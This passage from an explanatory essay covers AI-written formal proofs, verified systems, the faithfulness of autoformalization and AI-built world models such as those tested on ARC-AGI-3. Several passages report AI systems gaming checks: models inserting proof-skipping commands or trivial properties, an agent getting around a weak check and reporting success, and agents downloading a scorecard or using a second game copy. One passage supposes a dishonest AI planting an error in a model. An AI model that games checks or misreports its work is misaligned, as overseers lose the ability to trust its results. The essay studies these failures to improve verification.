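| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models usually wrote the program without trouble but struggled to prove it correct. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean came last because models had trained more on its mathematics than on its programs, and because five rounds of feedback are few for a language in which human authors get feedback constantly. Verus programs also have to handle the limits of real machines, such as integer overflow. Tasks involving arithmetic on very large numbers, such as *add*, were hard in all three languages. The share of these tasks that at least one model solved was 48 percent in Dafny, 13 percent in Lean and 5 percent in Verus.

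Some models inserted commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof, or replaced the property they had to prove with one that is always true. The researchers blocked these cheats with a separate program. They also found that about 9 percent of the specifications behind a sample of successful solutions were too weak, and that another 15 percent were poor translations of their originals. Like AlphaProof's mistranslated problems, these were still valid exercises, but different from the intended ones.

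These scores are a year old, and newer models would very likely do better. On the easier job of verifying existing Dafny programs, success had already risen from 68 to 96 percent in little more than a year. But most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. VERINA and CLEVER, two earlier sets of Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues included, also consist of small programs, yet only 25 percent of the VERINA tasks and 8 percent of the CLEVER tasks were solved by at least one model.

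Newer benchmarks test whole projects, in which a change to one function can break proofs in many other files. In *Vero* (2026), agents have to write every function in a project and prove in Lean that all the functions meet their specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which the AI has to complete or repair proofs in an existing project.

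Real systems are even harder. CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel that people verified by hand, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that AI methods often proved fewer than 30 percent of the mid-level lemmas, or intermediate results, in seL4 and in FSCQ, a verified file system. Many of these methods had the language model follow a set strategy for building a proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) instead gives a whole lemma to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, and lets the agent choose how to prove it.

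### Verified systems built mainly by AI

In the largest example so far, many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify the kernel of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the proof, which is in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proof has 1.6 million lines, eight times as many as the original proof of the seL4 kernel. That comparison overstates the agents' achievement, since the two projects used different proof assistants and a longer proof is not a better one, but the project does show that agents can manage a proof of this size.

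The project was managed much like a large program. Each agent had its own copy, and all of them shared written notes about the design, unfinished work and failed approaches. People have to watch how long the checking takes, because every rebuild delays the next round of work.

The agents also wrote specifications for individual functions. If one of these conflicted with another part of the kernel, Rocq would reject the proof of the theorem about the whole system, which limits the risk of having agents write them. This kind of assume-guarantee reasoning could also catch a conflict between separate models of a power grid and a truck fleet, as long as someone had thought to connect them.

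*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which gives the clearest figure for cost, describes security programs that AI coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. At that rate, the 20 person-years that went into seL4's proof would shrink to between half a person-year and one person-year, though nobody has shown that the saving would be as large for an operating system.

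Several defects survived the proofs. One program, which encodes data for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, was correct for only one choice of parameters. Another had a transposition error in how it derived keys, yet passed every check. In such cases the proof was valid, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. In another case, an agent found a way around a weak check and reported success. The paper concludes that how much an agent can do depends on how strong its feedback is.

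*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a more sweeping economic claim. In it, a former professor describes using many AI agents to build a verified system that runs from the application down to the chip. Engineers have long treated verification as an extra expense, but he argues that it now saves money because AI produces code faster than people can review it and only a machine can keep up. The evidence is his own account of one project, and he had spent years building proof systems before he started. His argument also requires something for the machine to check against, which a model of a hospital would lack.

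### Certificates for machines that move

For the rainwater tank, the certificate was a single function, *B*. For a machine that should return to rest after a disturbance, engineers look for a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at rest, positive in every other state, and always falling as the machine moves:

*V* > 0 and d*V*/d*t* < 0 in every state except rest.

Take a car's suspension, with a spring and a damper that resists motion. Let *x* be its distance from rest and *v* its speed, in units that make the mass, the stiffness and the damping all equal to 1. Then

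d*x*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = −*x* − *v*.

A neural network can propose a candidate for *V*, and a checking program can look for a state in which the candidate fails. Suppose that the network proposes *V* = *x*² + *v*². Differentiating gives d*V*/d*t* = −2*v*², which is zero whenever *v* is zero. The checker returns the state *x* = 1, *v* = 0 as a counterexample, and the network trains on it. A better candidate is

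*V* = *x*² + *xv* + *v*².

This time d*V*/d*t* = −*x*² − *xv* − *v*² = −*V*, so *V* falls by about 63 percent per unit of time and the suspension settles. The loop is like AlphaProof's, except that the checker's counterexamples also show where a candidate went wrong.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of variables needed to describe the machine. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed. A rigid drone has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Testing every combination of 100 values per variable takes 10,000 tests for the pendulum and 10²⁴ for the drone. Good checkers rule out whole regions instead of testing single points, but the number of regions can grow in the same way. A national power grid has thousands of variables, so engineers would probably have to divide it into parts and certify each one. More computing power and better search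 should help, as the labor view predicts.

They do not help with a worn damper. If the damper has lost its oil, the second equation becomes d*v*/d*t* = −*x*, and the same *V* changes at the rate *v*² − *x*². *V* rises whenever *v* is larger than *x*, and the car keeps bouncing. As with the tank in the storm, the proof is still correct, but it rests on a false assumption, here that the damper works. A mechanic would find the fault by pushing down on the car.

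### What carries over to world models

Many of the skills AI has learned from writing proofs would be useful to a modeler. AI can search for certificates such as *V* that people would struggle to find. It can track thousands of assumptions and work out which proofs fail when one changes. The xv6 project suggests that it can also fit many separately written parts into one large proof. In domains that people already understand, such as aircraft software, these skills remove a large share of the work.

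There is less reason to expect AI to make the same progress in modeling the world as in automating proof, because mathematics supplies its own definitions. The definition of a prime number fully determines which numbers are prime, so it doesn't have to match anything in the outside world. People had also written down many mathematical definitions before AI arrived. Google DeepMind credits the contributors to Lean and to Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, with making AlphaProof possible. No comparable library defines a recovered patient or a stable neighborhood, and a definition that suited one hospital might not suit the next.

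Mathematics also has an exact way to check proofs that takes very little computation. AlphaProof could attempt millions of problems in a few weeks because Lean checked every attempt. No equivalent program exists to check whether a world model allows everything the real environment can do. Developers have to test the model against recorded observations instead, and a model can agree with every observation and still be wrong.

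The rainwater tank shows how misleading that substitute can be. Suppose each year has a one in ten chance of a storm that exceeds the model's bound on inflow. The model then has a 90 percent chance of agreeing with the first year's records and about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of agreeing with ten years of records. The kernel would reject an invalid proof the first time it checked it, but this model's error could go undetected for a decade.

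Models of some systems are easier to test than models of the weather. An engineer can run a real chip millions of times in an hour and compare its behavior with a model of the chip. These tests will miss errors on inputs that nobody tries, but they give an AI plenty to learn from.

Where real feedback is slow, developers could train a modeling AI against a simulator or have a second AI grade its models. Either would give quick but inexact feedback, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever the simulator or grader accepts. If the simulator leaves out a neighbor's gutter, a model will not be penalized for omitting it too. The agent that got around a weak check and reported success was working on software, where a stronger check was available once somebody noticed the problem.

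## Whether anyone can check that a formal model describes the right thing

Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof and only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.

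A guarantee about a power grid cannot be stated in one line, because it depends on every equation, bound and definition in the model of the grid. The proof checker's kernel takes all of these as given. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the work left for people is checking the model's equations, bounds and definitions.

The kernel itself can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. The Lean Language Reference, in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, warns that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool meant for high-risk cases. A separately written checker called nanoda did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes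 in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a short example. Such bugs are serious, but one repair protects every later proof, whereas errors in world models have to be found one model at a time.

### A second inlet

Suppose an engineer asks an AI to model the rainwater tank. The engineer describes the pipe from the house roof but forgets the garage's smaller pipe, which has no valve. The AI writes the same model as before, with an inflow of at most 0.02 cubic meters a second, and proves that the water never passes 2.6 m. The kernel accepts the proof, and a search for contradictions in the model finds none.

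In a heavy shower, the garage pipe adds 0.01 cubic meters a second. If the house pipe is running at its full 0.02, the level climbs from 2.5 m to 2.65 m while the valve closes. It then keeps rising by 5 mm a second and reaches the rim 70 seconds later.

The AI translated the engineer's description perfectly, so a check of the translation would also pass. That check measures faithfulness, which is whether the model matches what the engineer said. Whether the engineer's description matches the actual tank is a separate question. Researchers have measured faithfulness in some detail, mostly in mathematics, where a textbook supplies the description and nobody has to inspect a physical system.

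### How often the translation is wrong

Experts can judge faithfulness by comparing the formal statement with the original. But they are slow, and they make mistakes in their own formal statements, so an AI translator could make some errors and still match people. *ReForm* (2025) found semantic errors in 16.4 percent of the human-written statements in miniF2F, the set of competition problems, and in 38.5 percent of those in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

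*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated check on Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. The check accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and if two language models each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases. Each pair of reviewers disagreed on between 9 and 24 percent of cases.

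| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People reviewed the agent's rejections, and two newer AI models reviewed the others. For Astra and Opus, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

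One of the agent's errors concerned sets of matrices closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that every matrix in such a set has an inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions, even though the theorem's conclusion is false for it. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so an expert can miss a wrong assumption even in a single line of algebra.

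Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more statements that compiled, but nearly half of these additional statements failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can change its meaning. This is most likely when the original statement is wrong. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that formalizes students' proofs as they write them, misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the system corrected a student's small slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, to get the step to compile. A system could correct an engineer's mistaken belief about a tank in the same way. The model might be better as a result, but the engineer would approve it without learning that it differed from what they believed.

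The newest models seem to make few errors when translating textbook mathematics. The judge rejected 54 translations by Astra and Opus, but the reviewers classified only 4 of them as real errors, so most of the mistakes now seem to be the judge's. This evidence is limited because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus was one of the reviewers.

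That creates a new difficulty. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *f* the share of good translations that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If *f* and *m* are both 10 percent, 79 percent of the judge's flags are correct when the translator is wrong 30 percent of the time, but only 8 percent are correct when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. In a world model with 10,000 definitions, of which 100 are wrong, the judge would catch 90 errors and raise 990 false alarms. An engineer would have to work through eleven false alarms for every real error, and the model would still contain 10 errors.

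Proof can replace the judge's opinion in some cases. Two formal statements are equivalent if a program can derive each from the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent. The search ended without deciding the other 70. The method also needs a statement that somebody already trusts, and no such statement exists for a new model of a hospital.

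Another approach is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating back can hide an error. A model might turn "the tank holds every storm" into a formula that means "the tank holds some storm", then translate it back as "every storm" because that makes more sense. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies a stricter version to traffic and wildlife rules, using a solver to check whether the round trip preserved each rule. In the human check of its results, one of the paper's authors judged only 25 rules.

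All these figures may overstate how well AI can build world models, because a world model consists largely of definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier work on faithfulness did not measure definitions.

### What changes when the subject is physical

Researchers have started using Lean to formalize physics, chemistry, control theory and power flow analysis. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor et al., 2026) formalizes nearly all the formal parts of a standard quantum computing textbook, yielding 1,019 theorems for AI systems to prove, and describes how such work goes wrong.

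Their simplest example is an exercise about a particle that starts from rest with constant acceleration *a*. The student has to show that the distance it covers grows with the square of the time. A formalizer could define "distance traveled" as ½*at*² and then prove that it equals ½*at*². Lean would accept this, although it contains no physics. A faithful version describes a path *x*(*t*) that satisfies

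*x*″(*t*) = *a*, *x*(0) = 0 and *x*′(0) = 0,

and derives *x*(*t*) = ½*at*² from these conditions.

This error is more likely in physics than in mathematics. Physicists write about a particle and the function that represents it as if they were the same thing. Someone has to decide which function represents the particle, and Yin and colleagues argue that a proof assistant cannot check that decision even in principle.

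A related error is to assume the conclusion. One published task was to prove that a quantum algorithm gives the right output, but in the formal version, what the algorithm does was an assumption, and the algorithm itself was never constructed. For the tank, the equivalent would be to assume that the controller keeps the water below 3 m and then prove that it does. This error would be easy to spot in a three-line model but harder in a large one, where the assumption might be in a different file from the theorem.

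Physical models are also subject to the ordinary errors of formal mathematics. In another task, the order of "for every" and "there exists" was wrong, which made the claim trivial. Saying that for every storm there is a tank that can hold it does not mean that one tank can hold every storm. Number types can also cause errors. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman note that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If a model uses natural numbers for liters of water, a tank with room for 6,000 liters and an inflow of 6,200 liters has a calculated spare capacity of 0. A specification that spare capacity must never be negative would therefore hold even when the tank overflows.

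*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to formalize physics faithfully than mathematics. A physicist worked with AI for about a month to formalize 200 university physics problems, for about $50. Every one compiled, but an AI judge found that only 72 percent preserved the logic of the original. Lean has no direct support for vector calculus or the notation of quantum mechanics, so the formal versions had to use substitutes. The judge is weak and probably failed some of the other 28 percent wrongly. However, it passed 98 percent of a set of formalized mathematics problems, so the difference is unlikely to be due entirely to the judge's errors.

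Formalization can reveal existing mistakes as well as introduce new ones. Yin and colleagues mention a particle physics project that exposed an error in a widely cited paper. This is a benefit for world modeling, but in all these projects the physics was already in a book, so the AI had to express it without having to discover which laws apply.

### Where verified software has failed

Verified software can still have bugs when its assumptions are wrong. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers.

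None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of these bugs could make IronFleet's tools report an incorrect program as verified. The other two were in specifications.

Chapar's algorithm was verified for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could restore an old value after a newer one had replaced it. Verdi's server was written as if a single read would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

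These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are a small sample, but the pattern is encouraging for closed systems. The faulty interfaces were typically a few hundred lines long, so people could read them, and a testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Software that AI has written and proved fails in similar places. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses data, and proved that

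decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

for any data *x* under a gigabyte. As kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts, a Claude agent then attacked the program with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that all Lean programs use, and a fault in the part of lean-zip that reads archives, which nobody had verified. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes could crash it. The theorem also says less than it appears to. A program that returned all data unchanged would satisfy it, so users need other theorems or tests to know that the program compresses anything.

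The faulty security programs in *The Prover Is the Judge* had errors inside the verified part, and only evidence from outside the project exposed them. The program with the transposition error completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program written by other people, but the first encrypted message failed. Official test data exposed the encoder that worked for only one choice of parameters. If the agent had written the tests, it could have repeated its misreading in them.

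Stating assumptions makes such failures easier to anticipate. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash. The proofs depend on explicit conditions about how the code runs and how large its inputs are, which anyone who uses a library can compare with their own case. A model of a city would need far more conditions, many of them hard to observe.

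### Asking people what they meant

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research thinks specifications have become the bottleneck in reliable software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both, and only the person who asked knows which.

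*SWE-Proof* (2026) supports him. Software-repair agents resolved many more issues when given a correct formal specification. Specifications the agents wrote themselves did not help, because they left out part of the required behavior.

Lahiri proposes two automatic tests. A specification is sound if it accepts every example that people know to be right, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered examples that it rejects. The completeness test caught a flaw in a specification that experts had rated "strong", which was for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the answer to be in both lists, with no repeats, so it accepted an empty answer even when the lists shared many elements.

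To save the user's time, a system called TiCoder asks only about inputs on which several candidate programs disagree. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. The gain is large, but the study was small and the programs were short.

The approach would work well for parts of the tank. If two candidate models disagree about whether water still enters while the valve is closing, the engineer can immediately say which is right. But if every candidate leaves out the garage pipe, they won't disagree about it, so no question about it will come up. The engineer also has to know the answer, and nobody has the authority on what a drug does to the liver that a developer has on what a program should do.

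### Looking for counterexamples and second opinions

Computers can find some errors in formal statements without human review. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search the statements for counterexamples and impossible assumptions. The programs raised 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants, and 398 of those warnings came with a machine-checked certificate of the fault. The totals count some problems more than once, so they are not an error rate, but they show that many defects had survived in widely used benchmarks.

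*Vero* uses AI agents to check specifications by trying to prove that they are false, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with one another. The agents found 38 defects in 9 of the 43 software projects, and people confirmed each one. Three specifications did not require a comparison function to behave consistently, so GPT-5.5 could supply an inconsistent one that made them impossible to satisfy.

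This is strong evidence that AI can help check AI's work. A counterexample can be checked independently, so nobody has to trust the agent that found it. But these searches find conflicts within the formal text, or between the text and a program. They would miss the omission of the garage pipe, because leaving it out of the model creates no such conflict.

Comparing independently built models can reveal some omissions. If three modelers each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking the pipe, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. But three AI systems working from the same description would all overlook the pipe every time if the description left it out. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own judges. Comparison helps most when the modelers use different sources, for instance if one reads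 the engineer's notes, another studies photographs and a third has the water bills.

ARIA's planned auditing tools combine several of these methods. Ammann points out that trust rests mainly on specifications and assumptions, so the tools would show people edge cases and direct their attention to the decisions that matter most. Her thesis presents these as capabilities to develop and includes no measurements of how many errors they would catch. The evidence from TiCoder and *Vero* makes the plan credible for software, but nobody has run a comparable test for scientific models.

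### Models that nobody can read

Proponents hope that AI will write models far larger than human teams could produce. Such a model might have a million lines. At 100 lines an hour, a careful audit would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work, and the AI could revise the model the next day. The model might also contain thousands of variables that predict well but correspond to nothing people have names for.

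If people audit every line, the model can grow only as large as they can read. Otherwise, they rely on the AI to be both competent and honest, and spot checks that reveal widespread mistakes can easily miss a single deliberate one. Suppose 1 percent of a model's 10,000 definitions contain accidental errors. An expert who checks 300 of them at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, and so of learning that the model is unreliable. If a dishonest AI has planted a single error, the same sample has a 3 percent chance of including it.

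Experts can make a model easier to check by dividing it into modules small enough to read, then using assume-guarantee reasoning to check that the modules fit together. Reusing definitions also helps expose errors. In the quantum library, 84 percent of the definitions and results behind the median textbook item are shared with at least one other item, so an error in a basic definition would have had to go unnoticed through many different proofs. Yin and colleagues add that this does not guarantee the definitions are right. Connections left out of every module also go unchecked, as with the power grid and the electric trucks, and a model with 100 modules has 4,950 pairs to consider.

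Refinement proofs let people read a small model in place of a large one. A function α translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple model. The proof shows that whenever the detailed model can move from state *s* to state *t*, the simple model can move from α(*s*) to α(*t*). If α also translates every starting state of the detailed model into a starting state of the simple one, then any limit that always holds in the simple model also holds for the detailed model's states after α translates them. IronFleet used this technique, and its verified protocol had no known bugs.

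People still have to read α. If it records the water level as the smaller of the true level and 3 m, an overflowing tank looks full, and the specification passes. The detailed model can also be faulty. If its assumptions contradict each other, it allows no behavior and therefore refines every simple model. Requiring it to reproduce some recorded storms would expose that fault. But a refinement proof cannot show that the detailed model allows everything the real tank can do, because the real tank is not a formal object.

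Prediction tests check a model against the real tank, and they work even if nobody understands the model. Engineers withhold some recordings from the AI, then compare the model's predictions with them. The next section covers how well AI-written models predict. Even with these tests, someone still has to know which variable in an unfamiliar model stands for spilled water, or the specification may limit the wrong quantity. A model with a planted error could also predict every ordinary day correctly and fail only under conditions that nobody thought to test. The garage pipe would be easier to detect, because the recordings would show the level still rising after the valve had closed, provided that it rained hard enough while someone was measuring.

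## Whether AI can find out how the world works and write it down

Modeling can mean writing down what somebody already knows, such as turning a rulebook and some recordings into a working simulator, or finding out something new, such as why patients on one ward recover faster than patients on another. Separating the two helps test the skeptics' claim that knowledge is the bottleneck.

Language models now write good simulators of small worlds, and in some of these worlds they discover the rules themselves. There is much less evidence that they can do this for large worlds, where no amount of intelligence could deduce some of the missing facts from existing records.

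### Writing a model as a program

Most of these systems write their world models as ordinary programs, usually in Python. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, gives three reasons: the finished program runs without the language model that wrote it, its results are exactly reproducible, and people can inspect and test it separately.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, described a method that later systems have built on. An agent starts by taking a few random actions in a simple game and recording what happens. Then it goes through a loop:

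1. GPT-4 reads a sample of the records and proposes a program that takes the state of the game and an action, and returns the next state and the reward.
2. The computer runs the program on every recorded action and compares the predictions with what happened.
3. GPT-4 sees some of the failures and repairs the code. Each repair creates another program, so the system has to choose which one to repair next. It favors programs that already explain most of the records but sometimes tries a neglected one.
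4. When a program fits all the records, the agent uses it to plan. If the game then does something the program did not predict, the repairs start again.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent had a working model after 50 actions and about $15 of computation. Conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn a basic version. A language model that chose each move directly, without writing a program, solved only about 15 percent of the basic levels. But Sokoban dates from 1982, and GPT-4's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it, so GPT-4 was largely writing down already published rules.

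When several programs fit the same records, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach its goal, because this optimism leads the agent to explore. If that program is wrong, an agent in a game wastes a few moves. A safety guarantee needs the opposite preference. If one program that fits the records predicts success and another predicts an accident, the verifier has to account for the possible accident.

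WorldCoder handled only games with no chance events and nothing hidden. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, moved on to Atari video games by splitting the model into hundreds of short programs. One might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. To predict a feature of the next frame, such as an object's speed, the system multiplies the programs' predictions together:

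P(next) ∝ *p*₁(next)^θ₁ × *p*₂(next)^θ₂ × …

A program that does not cover a feature gives every value of that feature the same probability, so it does not affect the prediction for that feature. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded frames as likely as possible, and the system drops programs with very low weights.

The hardest test was Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in which the player has to climb ladders and jump over skulls to reach a key. The system wrote a model of the game in more than 4,000 lines of code, based on less than a minute of play in which the player never scored. In one set of trials, an agent planning with this model got the key in 5 of 9 attempts. A standard learning algorithm never scored, even after 20 million steps. On Pong, the agent lost by about 12 points on average, while the standard algorithm won by 17 after 20 million steps.

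The Montezuma model was good enough to find the key but did not predict the game reliably. On randomly chosen frames, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder's method. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that their models tend to allow more futures than the game does, because Atari is too complex for a learned program to simulate exactly. A sound overapproximation may allow extra futures, but it must include every future the game can produce, and nobody proved that this model does.

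The programs take lists of objects as input, not raw pixels. The researchers had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Hidden cards and noisy sensors

Many facts that matter in a hospital can't be learned just by watching. Card games pose this problem in a controlled setting. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten games and recordings of five matches of each. They had invented four of the games, so the language model could not have seen those four before. For the five games in which players see everything, such as backgammon, Gemini produced correct models.

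The other five games involve hidden information. The recordings revealed it after the match in one version of the experiment and never revealed it in the other. The language model then had to write an extra program that guesses the hidden events from what one player saw. A guess passes if the game program, run on the guessed events, reproduces what the player saw. The table shows how often guesses passed in new matches for four of the games.

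| Game | Hidden events revealed afterward | Never revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 100% | 97% |
| Quadranto | 99% | 95% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 67% |
| Gin rummy | 54% | 10% |

In the bargaining game, the programs written without the hidden information passed every test on the recorded matches but failed a third of the tests on new ones.

Gin rummy was also hard because its scoring procedure is elaborate. Even with all the cards revealed, the model predicted only about three quarters of new moves correctly. The scoring rules were in the text, so a better programmer could get them right, and today's language models are much better programmers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. They would have less of an advantage if the cards were never revealed.

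Despite these errors, in nine of the ten games the agents that planned with the programs beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. In gin rummy this was mainly because Gemini played badly, so winning is poor evidence that a world model is accurate.

Noise causes another difficulty, because even a correct model won't reproduce noisy records exactly. If the sensor in the rainwater tank is accurate to within a centimeter, it may read 2.38 m when the true level is 2.37 m. A test that requires an exact match would reject the correct model and accept a program that had memorized the sensor's errors.

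Newer systems make the test less strict. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) presents Pinductor, which scores each program by how probable it makes the observations. *CASSANDRA* (2026) has a language model write code only for the predictable effects of actions and handles chance separately. *PatchWorld* (2026) guards against memorization by accepting a repair only if it improves predictions on a validation set of recordings.

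These are sensible solutions to noise, but they do not remove the difficulty of modeling an open domain. Pinductor, for example, starts with a compact description of what the hidden state can contain. People can easily supply that for a card game, but for a hospital, deciding which hidden things might matter is a large part of the problem.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of discovery because nobody tells the agent the rules. In its abstract, turn-based games, the agent has to work out what its actions do, how the game responds and even what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time, so random experimenting lowers the score.

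In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, for about $26,000. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and this one lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent with the same harness.

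Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It scored 96.7 percent there even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9 percent figure with Sol's 7.8 percent, since the two models took different tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar settings greatly improved Sol's results. Much of the difficulty was therefore in remembering what the agent had already discovered.

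ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had made up. On 96 percent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the skeptics' claim. An AI can acquire knowledge that nobody gave it and write it down, if it can act and see the result.

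A verifier would need those rules as a precise program, and agents may not write one unless asked. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3*, compared coding agents given different instructions on the 25 public games. Some had to keep only a written description of the game. Others had to maintain a Python simulator, simplify it regularly and check that it reproduced every past observation exactly.

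| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Checked simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | 98.8 |

The agents in the last row were slightly newer versions. At maximum effort, both kinds of Sol agent finished every level with far fewer actions than people needed. The games were already public when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Sol, so these models may have seen them in training and may score lower on new games.

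The checked simulator improved results in every comparison, but using a stronger language model usually improved them much more. With Sol at maximum effort, the simulator also took more than three times as much computation. A company that only wants its agent to win has little reason to use it. The result is more encouraging for GS AI, because requiring an explicit, tested model did not make the agents any worse.

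Rodionov stresses that checking a simulator against past observations does not guarantee that it will predict future ones correctly. Such checks also did not stop agents from getting stuck. In one run, an agent with a checked simulator scored less than 5 percent on a game that the same type of agent had completed perfectly with different settings.

Not every agent tried to understand the game. Rodionov (2026) reports in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that, before he had properly isolated the agents, one appears to have recovered the game's real name and downloaded a scorecard from the internet. Another seems to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. He discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

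### Why these worlds are still closed

An ARC-AGI-3 game starts out unfamiliar, but its designers have already done the hardest part of the modeling. They chose a small set of actions and objects, fixed the rules, and made sure a person could work the rules out by playing. An agent trying to explain why a block moved has only a few things on the screen to consider, whereas a doctor trying to explain why a patient got worse might have to consider a drug, an infection, a mistake in the records, or something that happened at home.

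The agent also gets immediate and unambiguous feedback. If its theory is wrong, the next frame often shows it, and the game signals when a level is complete. Mistakes do little harm because an agent that loses can restart the level. The equivalent for the rainwater tank would be holding the valve open in a storm, watching the water spill over the rim, and then returning the tank to its earlier state.

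In his ablation study, Rodionov uses "world" to mean only the bounded game, and he did not test noisier, less structured or real environments. Success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that AI can find the rules of a closed world by experiment. An open domain adds causes that may not have appeared yet and people who change their behavior, and often the agent cannot safely experiment.

### What records cannot reveal

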